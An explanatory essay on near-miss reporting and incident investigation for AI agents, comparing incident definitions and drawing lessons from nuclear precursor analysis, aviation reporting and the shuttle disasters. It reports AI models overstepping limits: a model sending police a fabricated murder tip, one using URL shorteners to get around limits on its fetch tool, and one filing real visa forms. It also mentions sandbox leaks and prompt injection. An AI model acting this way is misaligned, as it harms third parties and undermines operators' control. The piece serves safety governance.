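# Near-miss reporting and incident investigation in AI development, and how delays hide risk

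## What is a near miss, and what happens after one?

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Aviation, nuclear power and healthcare have well-established systems for reporting near misses, because a near miss can expose a weakness before it hurts anybody. The next step, incident investigation, is to find out why the event happened and change whatever allowed it. AI developers have come to both practices late. In 2026, AI systems from several laboratories acted on real websites and networks in ways nobody had asked for, and in some cases the laboratory found out only weeks or months later.

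In one of the milder cases, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder in July 2026. In this test, the model had to think up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then perform them, according to Anderson's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information from the public. The model filled in the form and claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. The site's spam filter flagged the message and stopped it from going further. If the filter had missed it, a person would still have reviewed it, as the department requires for all tips, according to Fox 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website*.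 The police didn't know about the incident until Anthropic told them.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe a sequence that starts with a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm. In this case, the hazard was a test that let a model act on live websites under incomplete instructions, which prohibited creating accounts and submitting destructive content but did not explicitly rule out sending forms. When a hazard meets the outside world, Wei and Heim call the result a situation. Here, that happened when the random selection picked a police page with a working form. An event that follows is a near miss if it could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event if it did. Both count as "incidents", while hazards and situations are only "issues".

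By that scheme, the false tip was a near miss. If it had got through the spam filter and the reviewer had believed it, a detective might have spent a day on it or questioned a passer-by who matched the description, which would have made it a harm event. The model's behaviour would have been the same in both cases. The tip was stopped by a filter that Anthropic didn't own and didn't know about when it designed the test.

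The city's Law Department, its technology office and the mayor's executive team all spent working hours on the matter afterwards, and a strict reader could call that harm. The usual practice is to exclude the effort of responding, because otherwise every near miss that was investigated would count as a harm event.

### Some terms from AI

A language model such as Claude takes in text and produces text. It becomes an *agent* when software around it, called scaffolding, gives it tools, such as a web browser or command line, and lets it choose its own steps towards a goal. This is close to the definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). The guidance uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most people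 would write AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces this to an executive order on official vocabulary. The term implies nothing about how clever the systems are.

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. When testing hacking skill, developers often reduce the safeguards that apply to ordinary users, because a refusal shows little about the model's ability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that these tests reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that they run many thousands of times. A *sandbox* is a closed-off computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside it, but it sometimes fails to do so. In three cases that Anthropic made public in July, the models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation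 partner had left them connected.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards successful attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Agents also act during this training, so an incident can happen before a model has any users. A *transcript* is the stored record of what a model was told, wrote and did in one run. The *chain of thought* is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. It is part of the transcript if the developer keeps it.

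### Harm, or loss of control

Safety specialists disagreed about the term "near miss" long before AI agents existed. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004), a report on healthcare, notes that the literature defines it in various ways. In AI, specialists also disagree about the word "incident." The Future Society (2026), reporting on a roundtable in Athens, listed inconsistent and unclear definitions first among its findings.

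*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and divides them into those that include near misses and those that generally require actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, requires that harm occurred. Its list includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The EU AI Act excludes near misses and uses the narrower term "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. California's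 SB 53 also mostly covers actual harm, but it includes cases where a model deceives its own developer to get round controls, which can happen before any harm.

The federal guidance of October 2026 instead defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or the operator's means of oversight. This applies whether or not an outside party is affected. A "control near-miss" stops short of this but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. NIST, NSA and CISA explain that a system or its information is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident.

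"Near miss" has two easily confused meanings: an event that falls short of harm, and one that falls short of a loss of control. An event can be a near miss in the first sense and a full incident in the second, and the Philadelphia tip may be an example. Its status as a control incident is debatable, because the operator had told the model to invent tasks and carry them out, which it did, and no written rule forbade using the form. But the definition also covers *implicit* policies, and it is hard to imagine that the test designer meant to permit fabricated witness statements to a murder inquiry.

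| Definition | Must harm have occurred? | The false tip | An agent that leaves its limits and touches nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | No, near harm is enough | Incident | Incident only if harm was close |
| Wei and Heim | No | Near miss, therefore an incident | Incident only if it could have caused harm |
| OECD | Yes | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| EU AI Act ("serious incident") | Yes, from a short list | Nothing | Nothing |
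| NIST, NSA and CISA ("control incident") | No | Probably an incident | Incident, if the action was significant |

The word "uninstructed" has drawn criticism because it excludes actions directed by an adversary, for instance through prompt injection, where an outsider plants instructions in text that the agent will read. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga calls this a blind spot, because the affected organisation suffers just as much whether or not an adversary directed the agent. He sells security products, but his point is fair, if incomplete. The counterargument is that the two kinds of event need different fixes. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, distinguishes cases where somebody is trying to make the system misbehave from cases where nobody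 told it to. A developer needs to separate these cases to learn why its agents act without instruction, though a hospital whose records an agent has altered can reasonably want both kinds in the same list.

Even within NIST, the terms are not settled. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) uses "SI incidents" both for attacks on AI systems and for harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The agency is now considering splitting its general incident-response guide between these two categories, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

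### Two hard cases

The definitions differ most clearly when an agent steps outside its task but affects nobody. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the report that made the Philadelphia tip public, describes a nearly pure example, in which Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its webpage-fetching tool. It is hard to name anyone who was harmed, so the OECD and EU definitions would not count it. Under the near-harm definitions, the answer depends on what could have happened, and someone with enough imagination can argue that almost any action could have led to disaster, or that it could not have.

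The control definition avoids that argument. The operator set the limit on the fetch tool and the model got round it, and anyone with the transcript can confirm both facts. Whether the action was "significant" is still open, because the guidance gives no scale. It advises developers to set their own severity scores and lists a common scoring method as future work. Anthropic judges that the behaviours in its October report had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. That may well be right, but the company is grading its own events on its own scale. For a developer's internal register, the control definition still looks better, since staff can apply it on the day without first agreeing on a hypothetical.

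*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists 44 cases so far in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. This criterion includes some events that caused no harm, but applying it requires a judgement about what the agent knew.

Sidhu and colleagues list among the unsolved problems whether a failure that happens again counts as one incident or many. Anthropic's October disclosures included an example. A model under test had a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, or closed by accident, the model went to the real State Department website and submitted the real form. By Hoefer's account, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, in May and August, and the department processed none of them. This could be counted as one fault, two episodes, or 20 submissions to a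 live government system. The Mitiga executive's figures show how widely totals can vary. He puts the number of cases that four laboratories disclosed between July and October at roughly 30, and his own tally of documented instances at more than 80.

A sensible register has one entry per fault, which records how many times the fault occurred and out of how many runs. If a fault shows up in a thousand runs, a thousand separate entries would bury everything else in the register, while one entry marked "one incident" would make a constant failure look like a one-off. The number of runs matters as much as the number of events. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of performing some action in each run, independently of the other runs, a hundred runs have about a 10% chance of revealing it at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), and a thousand runs have about a 63% chance. A single sighting in a thousand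 runs is thus a very different finding from a single sighting in ten, though a count of events alone would record both as "one".

### From detection to sharing

Cybersecurity teams have long worked with a cycle of four phases. A speaker's abstract published by NIST (2026) lists them as preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The October guidance has five phases: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Dividing the work into six steps is more useful for following a single event from the moment it happens.

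*Detection* is the first step, and the hardest one for near misses. After a harm event, there is usually a victim who complains. In Philadelphia, the filter worked so well that nobody had a reason to look. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Without an injured person, many of these reports would probably not be made. High-risk industries compensate with formal near-miss surveillance, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

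*Logging* has two parts, the machine records and the incident record. Recording of machine data (transcripts, network traffic, permissions) has to be set up before the event, because nobody can create those records afterwards. Somebody opens the incident record when the event is discovered. It links the machine records and adds the organisational background, such as who approved the test and which safeguards they assumed were working. Logging matters more for AI than for most software. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a federal workshop pointed out that an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce the event.

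*Classification* determines what kind of event it was and how severe, and so who has to look at it and whom the organisation must tell. An organisation can sort events by cause or by harm, and the groupings will differ. The false tip ranks near the bottom by harm, but by cause it belongs with the visa applications, since in both cases a model submitted a real form that it should have left alone.

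The aim of *investigation* is to explain what caused an incident, in a way the evidence supports. Investigators would have to explain why the test used live pages, why the instructions didn't mention forms, and why nobody noticed for weeks, rather than only report that the model sent a false tip.

*Corrective action* is a change that removes a cause or strengthens a safeguard, followed by a check that the change works. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic told the police it had ended the automated test and added a validation step for future tests. Ending the test contained the problem. The validation step is the corrective action, provided somebody confirms that it would have stopped the false tip, for example by replaying the original run against it. The National Law Review mentions this method among the federal practices.

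*Sharing* passes the lesson to people who were not involved. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated authority. Telling the affected party is a separate duty. The distinction matters because people who expect a fine are less likely to come forward, so reporting systems seldom manage to serve both learning and accountability, as Wei and Heim observe.

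### Three lags

"The delay" in a news story usually combines several intervals. The *detection lag* is the time from the event to its discovery by the responsible organisation. Two more intervals begin at discovery. The *notification lag* ends when the organisation tells the affected party or the authorities, and the *investigation lag* ends when it has a supported account of the causes. An organisation can be quick on one and slow on the other, for example by notifying people long before it understands what happened.

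The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the department, the detection lag accounted for 72 and the notification lag for nine. A rule requiring Anthropic to notify the police on the day of discovery would have eliminated only the nine-day notification lag. The company reported ending the test only after the discovery, so the hazard seems to have persisted throughout the 72-day detection lag.

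## What does a near miss show, and how is it misread?

Failing to notice a near miss for 72 days matters only if near misses are evidence about future accidents. The usual argument is that near misses and accidents share causes. If a train misses a track worker by a second, the plan for closing the line was as bad as if the train had hit him. Britain's rail accident investigators, RAIB (2026), write that "a string of near misses will ultimately lead to an accident", and they point to a track worker's death in Hertfordshire in March 2026. They were still investigating that death, so it illustrates the claim more than it proves it.

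A better-documented pair of incidents comes from nuclear power. In September 1977, a pressure-relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open, but the plant was not damaged. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators misread their instruments, and part of the core melted.

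One pair of events can't show how often this happens. Safety specialists have argued about the general rule for most of a century, and much of the argument is about one diagram.

### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, proposed in the 1930s that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody. The numbers form a triangle when drawn as layers, with the near misses at the base. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, trace the ratio to his analysis of about 50,000 incidents. Nobody can check the ratio now, because the original data are no longer available and Heinrich did not clearly define the difference between minor and major injuries.

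*New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention* (Krause, 2010) separates two claims in the triangle. The descriptive claim, that mild events outnumber severe ones, is true in most workplaces. The predictive claim is that a site that reduces its mild events will also reduce its severe ones. Managers have spent a lot of money on the predictive claim, which Manuele (2017) calls a myth embedded in the profession. He argues that severe injuries often occur with no warning from minor ones. For example, a campaign to reduce cut fingers may not prevent falls from a roof.

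The evidence that mild and severe events share causes is mixed. Yorio and Moore cite a study by Saloniemi and Oksanen that found different causes, and one by Wright and van der Schaaf that found the same causes. There is less support for a fixed ratio of mild to severe events. Taxis and colleagues looked for one in healthcare and found none. According to *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, from the American Society of Safety Professionals, rates of serious injury and death fell much more slowly over a decade than rates of milder injury, whereas under a fixed ratio they would have fallen together.

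Yorio and Moore ran the most useful test, because they followed individual workplaces over time. They studied 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and asked whether the events at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. Every category of event did when analyzed separately. Each additional permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death the next year by 6.6, and each additional reportable event without an injury multiplied them by 1.08.

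But big mines have more incidents of every kind, including deaths. When Yorio and Moore controlled for hours worked and the other categories, the two multipliers shrank to 1.37 and 1.02. The multiplier for ordinary injuries, with or without lost working days, fell to 1.01, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

The near misses kept some predictive value, but nearly 150,000 ordinary injuries did not. This is probably because federal rules require mines to report only near misses that could have killed someone: explosions, floods, roof falls, failed hoists and fires that burn for more than half an hour. Mines with a death in the following year had reported 1.21 such events per 200,000 working hours, against 0.18 at the other mines. For injuries with lost days, the relative difference was much smaller, at 3.62 against 1.70.

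The triangle's shape also depends on what people are required to report. The mines reported 22,140 events without injury and 99,643 injuries with lost days, so their triangle is narrower at the base than in the middle.

Heinrich's idea survives in a narrower and more useful form than the triangle. A near miss is informative about severe accidents when it is a *precursor*, an event that completes part of the sequence that leads to such an accident. A register that mixes precursors with trivial slips will mostly track the slips, because there are more of them.

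### What had already failed, and what was left

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been scoring precursors since 1979. For each event, its analysts calculate how likely the reactor core was to be damaged, given what had actually failed. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. Analysts start with a risk model of the particular plant, a branching diagram of what has to go wrong before the core overheats, with a probability on each branch. They mark the failed equipment as failed, leave the rest at its normal failure rate, allow for repairs the crew could have made in time, and recalculate.

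The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply. It has two diesel generators, each with a 2% chance of failing when needed, and if both fail, the crew has a 10% chance of not restoring power in time. If the failures are independent, the chance of core damage is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 25,000. Now suppose one generator does fail. The chance of core damage rises to 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 500. Nobody is hurt in either case, but the second event is 50 times as likely to end in core damage.

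Something like this happened at the Catawba plant in South Carolina in February 1996. A transformer shorted out in a storm, and the plant lost outside power. One generator started but couldn't deliver electricity for nearly two and a half hours because a breaker failed to close. The NRC's far more detailed model also gave about 1 in 500.

A fault can count as a precursor even if the broken part is never needed. Suppose one generator at the same plant is broken for a month without anyone noticing. If outside power fails once in 50 years on average, the chance of losing it in that month is 1 in 600, and the broken generator adds roughly 3 in a million to the risk of core damage, which is above the NRC's threshold of 1 in a million. A fault that lasts two months adds twice as much risk. One precursor in 2024 was a failed ventilation control for a generator room, which had left a safety function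 degraded for 274 days.

Analysts also look for equipment outages that overlap. In one of the NRC's examples, a generator fails its monthly test, and investigators conclude that it would have failed at any time since its last successful test. The plant's other generator was out for planned maintenance for five days of that month. The plant therefore had no working generator for those five days, but each record looks routine and nobody on site would have noticed.

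The NRC calls an event an important precursor if it had at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to core damage, and a significant one at 1 in 1,000. In 1975 an engineer at Browns Ferry in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the cables that ran the safety systems. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling, and operators cooled it with pumps meant for other jobs. The NRC puts the chance of core damage that day at 40%. In a record that lists only accidents, that day would look the same as an uneventful one.

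### Twelve near misses in a thousand runs

The same logic applies to an AI agent, at least in theory. Suppose a developer has run an agent 1,000 times without any harm. If each run has the same independent probability *p* of harm, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, which is the upper limit for *p* at the usual 95% confidence level. Statisticians approximate this limit by dividing three by the number of runs, a shortcut called the rule of three. A thousand harmless runs are therefore consistent with any rate from zero to three harms per thousand runs, and narrowing that range tenfold would take 10,000 harmless runs.

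Now suppose that the logs of those 1,000 runs contain twelve near misses, and that investigators judge each to have had a 5% chance of ending in harm. The expected number of harms is 12 × 0.05, or 0.6 per 1,000 runs, which gives the developer an estimate in place of a ceiling. The chance that at least one of the twelve would end in harm was 46% (1 − 0.95¹²), so the developer had only a 54% chance of a clean record.

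The estimate is only as good as the two numbers behind it.

| Assumption | Near misses | Chance that each ended in harm | Expected harms per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 12 | 5% | 0.6 |
| Half of the near misses never surfaced | 24 | 5% | 1.2 |
| Investigators were too optimistic | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |
| Both | 24 | 20% | 4.8 |

The clean record still lets a developer more or less rule out the bottom row, because if that row were true, the chance of getting through 1,000 runs without harm would have been about 0.5%. The other three rows remain possible, and they differ by a factor of four. The calculation also leaves out any harm that could happen in a way nobody has yet seen in a near miss.

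Nuclear regulators can trust the count because plants have little choice about reporting. According to Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, compliance is "virtually absolute" because the law requires the reports, resident inspectors at every plant would spot an omission, and the penalties are severe. The conditional probability comes from decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail.

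AI developers have neither advantage. For the false tip in Philadelphia, the probability of harm was the chance that the spam filter would miss the message multiplied by the chance that a human reviewer would believe it, and nobody has published either figure. Developers can re-run a model from a chosen point in its transcript to see how often it would have gone further, but this does not test a police department's spam filter. Any figure for such an event is a judgement, and a developer should publish it as a range.

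### Why a near miss feels like a success

People often don't treat a near miss as bad news. The underlying habit is one that Baron and Hershey described in 1988 and called outcome bias. People rate the same decision, made on the same information, as better when it happens to turn out well.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, studied near misses, which they define as events where chance helped to avert a failure. Participants, including NASA staff, assessed a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right place. In a third, the spacecraft was lost without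 that luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one who lost the spacecraft.

In a second experiment, participants had to decide for themselves whether to drive a Mars rover when a dust storm threatened. Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on failures and gave one group an additional paragraph about earlier near misses. The group that read about the near misses took more risk.

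Some of that boldness may be reasonable. Suppose someone doesn't know whether storms wreck a rover 10% or 40% of the time and considers both rates equally likely, which makes the average risk 25%. After three storms without damage, the 10% rate has become more likely, and by Bayes' rule the average risk falls to about 17%. Survival is therefore evidence of lower risk, but it is a mistake to let the estimate drop to nearly zero, or to keep lowering it when the odds are already known.

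Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin later studied when a near miss produces complacency and when it produces action, in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012). They found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen take it as a sign of resilience, underestimate the next hazard and do less about it, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened take it as a sign of vulnerability and protect themselves more. For example, people whose house is still standing after a hurricane can easily take that as a sign of resilience, but they will find it much harder to overlook their vulnerability if the storm also dropped a tree on their empty car.

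Tinsley and colleagues found the pattern in decisions about hurricanes and about oil rigs in a storm's path, and among people with different amounts of real experience of such hazards. However, Dillon and Tinsley worked on both papers, so the later one extends the finding but does not independently replicate it. The underlying outcome bias has firmer support, since Aiyer and colleagues repeated Baron and Hershey's main experiment in 2023 and found the effect again.

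BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study from outside the laboratory, which examined anomalies on unmanned NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. NASA was more likely to recognise near misses, and less likely to treat them as successes, when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. This link comes from historical records and could have other explanations, but it suggests that the tendency to misread near misses can change.

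The false tip can be read as a sign of resilience, because the spam filter worked, a human reviewer stood behind it, and the system as a whole was sound. It can also be read as a sign of vulnerability, because every safeguard on the developer's side had failed before the message reached the police website. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the second identifies something for the developer to fix.

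### Challenger and Columbia

The experiments deal with single judgements. The two space shuttle disasters show what can happen when an organisation keeps treating near misses as evidence of resilience for years.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. Engineers had seen gas damage to an O-ring as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for none. They studied the damage, calculated that the ring could lose more material and still seal, noted that there was a second ring behind it, and declared the risk acceptable. When worse damage appeared on later flights, they accepted it after going through the same steps.

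The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this the *normalisation of deviance*. She argued that it did not require anyone to break a rule. The engineers and managers documented each anomaly, followed the procedures, and used every safe return as part of the argument for the next launch. The damage in 1985 would have alarmed an outsider who compared it with the original design, but insiders were comparing it with the previous year's damage.

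On the night before the Challenger launch, with temperatures near freezing in the forecast, engineers discussed whether cold made the O-rings less reliable. They looked mainly at the flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern, rather than at how often damage occurred across all flights. The presidential commission on the accident later added the undamaged flights. Three of the 20 launches with joints at 66°F (19°C) or warmer had O-ring damage, compared with all four launches at 63°F (17°C) or colder.

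The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan had attributed the launch decision to culture when she should have attributed it to power, since managers had overruled engineers who did not see the damage as normal. One of those engineers, Roger Boisjoly, worked at the company that built the boosters. He had warned his superiors in writing six months earlier that a failed seal could kill people, and he and his colleagues argued against the launch the night before. Hindsight is also a problem for Vaughan's account, because engineers accept small anomalies in every complicated machine, most of which never cause an accident, and it is easy to pick out the deviant one after the crash.

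Perrow is right about the final night, but his objection doesn't explain the years before it, when the boosters kept flying with damaged seals and few people protested. By the time the engineers did, accepting damage had become customary, so they had to prove that the launch was unsafe. The hindsight problem is more serious, and precursor analysis partly answers it. Asking how likely a burn-through was once one ring had eroded would at least have separated this anomaly from the harmless ones beforehand.

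It happened again seventeen years later, in January 2003, when a piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank shortly after launch and made a hole in the left wing. Hot gas entered through the hole when the shuttle returned on 1 February, and all seven people aboard died. Under the design rules, no debris should hit the shuttle. But the accident board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights for which it had pictures, and that managers had come to see the dents as a repair job between missions. Vaughan worked on the board's report, so the report's agreement with her theory isn't an independent test of it.

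Columbia also shows why many mild near misses can mislead. Most of the foam was small, so the safe landings were mostly evidence about small pieces. The piece that hit the wing was large and came from a ramp near the front of the tank. Foam had come off that ramp on only seven known flights, including Columbia's last. On one of them, in October 2002, the foam struck a booster, and NASA kept flying. The earlier ramp losses were the precursors to the accident, but they were a small part of a record made up mostly of harmless dents.

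Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, expect a similar drift around AI systems. They argue that each satisfactory use makes people rely on a system a little more, whether or not they have better grounds for doing so, and that severe failures are too rare to correct the excess reliance. They call the gap between people's reliance and the grounds for it "calibration debt". The paper is a perspective piece without new data, so this is still a hypothesis. But people could develop false confidence far faster in an agent that completes thousands of runs a day than in a shuttle that flew a few times a year.

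### When the count goes up

An organisation that learns to recognise near misses will report more of them, so it will seem to have become more dangerous. The number of reports is the number of runs multiplied by the average number of near misses per run and the share of near misses that people report. If a developer doubles its runs and goes from reporting 20% of near misses to reporting 60%, its count of reports will rise sixfold with no change in how the agents behave. If the agents also had half as many near misses per run, the count would still triple.

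The nuclear record contains several figures that are easy to misread. Sattison reports 63 precursors for 1987 and 32 for 1988, but almost all of the drop came from the programme's decision to start leaving out events below 1 in a million. By that standard, 1987 had 33 precursors. He concludes that nobody should read overall risk trends off the programme's yearly reports, because the selection criteria and the models changed too often.

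The number of precursors and the estimated risk can also change differently when the selection criteria stay the same. Sattison gives 169 precursors and an estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979, and 58 precursors and an estimated 0.16 cases per 1,000 reactor-years for 1980 and 1981. He describes the yearly number of precursors as about the same, though his totals suggest that it nearly doubled. Either way, the estimated risk fell by a factor of 14 because the later events were further from damaging a core.

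More recent figures show the same thing about severity. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors for 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme's history. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the risk from all 74. Preventing 30 of the other 72 would have reduced the count by about 40% but the risk by only perhaps a seventh.

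A rise in reported near misses can mean better reporting or greater danger. To tell which, an organisation needs a rough estimate of how many near misses go unreported. In aviation, a study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reach the federal reporting systems. Such estimates let analysts separate a change in reporting from a change in the number of collisions. AI developers could get a rough equivalent by having people read a random sample of transcripts in full and check how many of the near misses they find were already in the register. They would need to repeat this, because events discovered late keep raising the totals for months that had seemed to have few.

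The mix of mild and serious events also helps explain why a count has risen. People tend to report frightening events even under a poor system, so better reporting should add mostly mild ones. If the count doubles while serious precursors per thousand runs stay level, better reporting is the likelier explanation. If serious precursors per thousand runs rise too, the agents or their safeguards have probably got worse.

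## How does aviation collect reports and investigate?

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic clearance as they approached Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

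The United States now divides the work between two bodies, neither of which regulates airlines. NASA collects voluntary reports of things that went wrong or nearly did, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents.

### Why pilots report to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control. In 1975 it began collecting reports itself, and an early form promised no disciplinary action for incidents reported within five days. But pilots who filled in the form were reporting their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA recognised that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, so it asked NASA to receive the reports and agreed to pay for the work. The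 Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics screen each report within five working days. NASA sends reports that describe a crime to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports that describe an accident to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporter's name still attached in both cases.

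All other reports are confidential. Analysts combine reports about the same event into one record and select some for closer review. They may phone the reporter to clarify details, which they couldn't do if reports were anonymous. They then remove all identifying details, send the reporter a time-stamped strip from the top of the form as a receipt, and destroy the original. After that, NASA can't tell the FAA who filed the report.

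When a report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, but it can't order a repair. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport replied that the markings met the standard but that it would repaint, enlarge and move one of them. NASA also doesn't verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, so each one is a lead for someone else to follow up.

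### What the reporter gets in return

The FAA offers two protections, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. It will not use a report to NASA as evidence against anyone, except where the report concerns a crime or an accident. And if it learns of a violation in some other way, for example from radar, it may still record the violation but will impose no fine or suspension on a person who reported it to NASA. Four conditions apply to this second protection:

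- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The first condition is the most disputed. The 1982 case *Ferguson v. NTSB* was the "gold standard" for interpreting it until recently, according to Rotor & Wing International. The court held that an act is not inadvertent if it results from a purposeful choice. For example, knocking over a cup of coffee is inadvertent, but if someone chose to leave it on the edge of a table, the spill is not, even if nobody wanted it.

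This is a working example of just culture, the rule that honest errors go unpunished but recklessness and concealment are punished. The ten-day limit does much to discourage concealment, because a pilot who waits a month to see whether the FAA noticed loses the protection.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. In the first half of 2025 it averaged 11,000 a month, according to ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). NASA says the monthly total now generally exceeds 10,000, although it lists 8,846 for February 2026. Airline and air-taxi pilots filed a little over half of those. ASRS issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 250 reports.

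### Recorders catch what nobody reports

Alongside ASRS, airlines run their own Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs), in which pilots and other staff report to their employer under similar protections. Air traffic controllers have an equivalent programme. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

All of these reporting systems depend on someone noticing an event and writing it up. Monthly ASAP reports from members of ACSF, a safety foundation for charter operators, fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF suggested that better training, better compliance and the end of winter weather might explain the drop, but it could not rule out that people had become less likely to report events.

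Flight-data monitoring doesn't have this problem. Airlines download recorder data from ordinary flights, and software searches it for anything unusual. ASIAS, a joint programme of the FAA and the industry, pools the results.

Automatic recordings and pilots' reports can give very different pictures of the same place. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that first warns pilots of nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, tells them to climb or descend. Around Reagan National Airport in Washington, recorders logged 5,328 of the first type of warning about helicopters from 2021 to 2024, or 111 a month, according to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The true number was probably higher, because only about 42% of flights record these warnings. Over roughly the same period, airline pilots filed about 1.5 reports a month on close calls with helicopters there. The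 system told pilots to climb or descend because of a helicopter about 1.6 times a month, so perhaps pilots mostly reported the encounters that required them to act.

### How an accident investigation works

Accident investigators in most countries follow Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, a set of standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. Under Annex 13, the only objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to assign blame or liability. Courts and regulators can still do that in separate proceedings.

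Since 1975, the NTSB has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. The FAA writes the rules, approves the aircraft and employs the controllers, so if it investigated accidents, it would often be investigating its own work.

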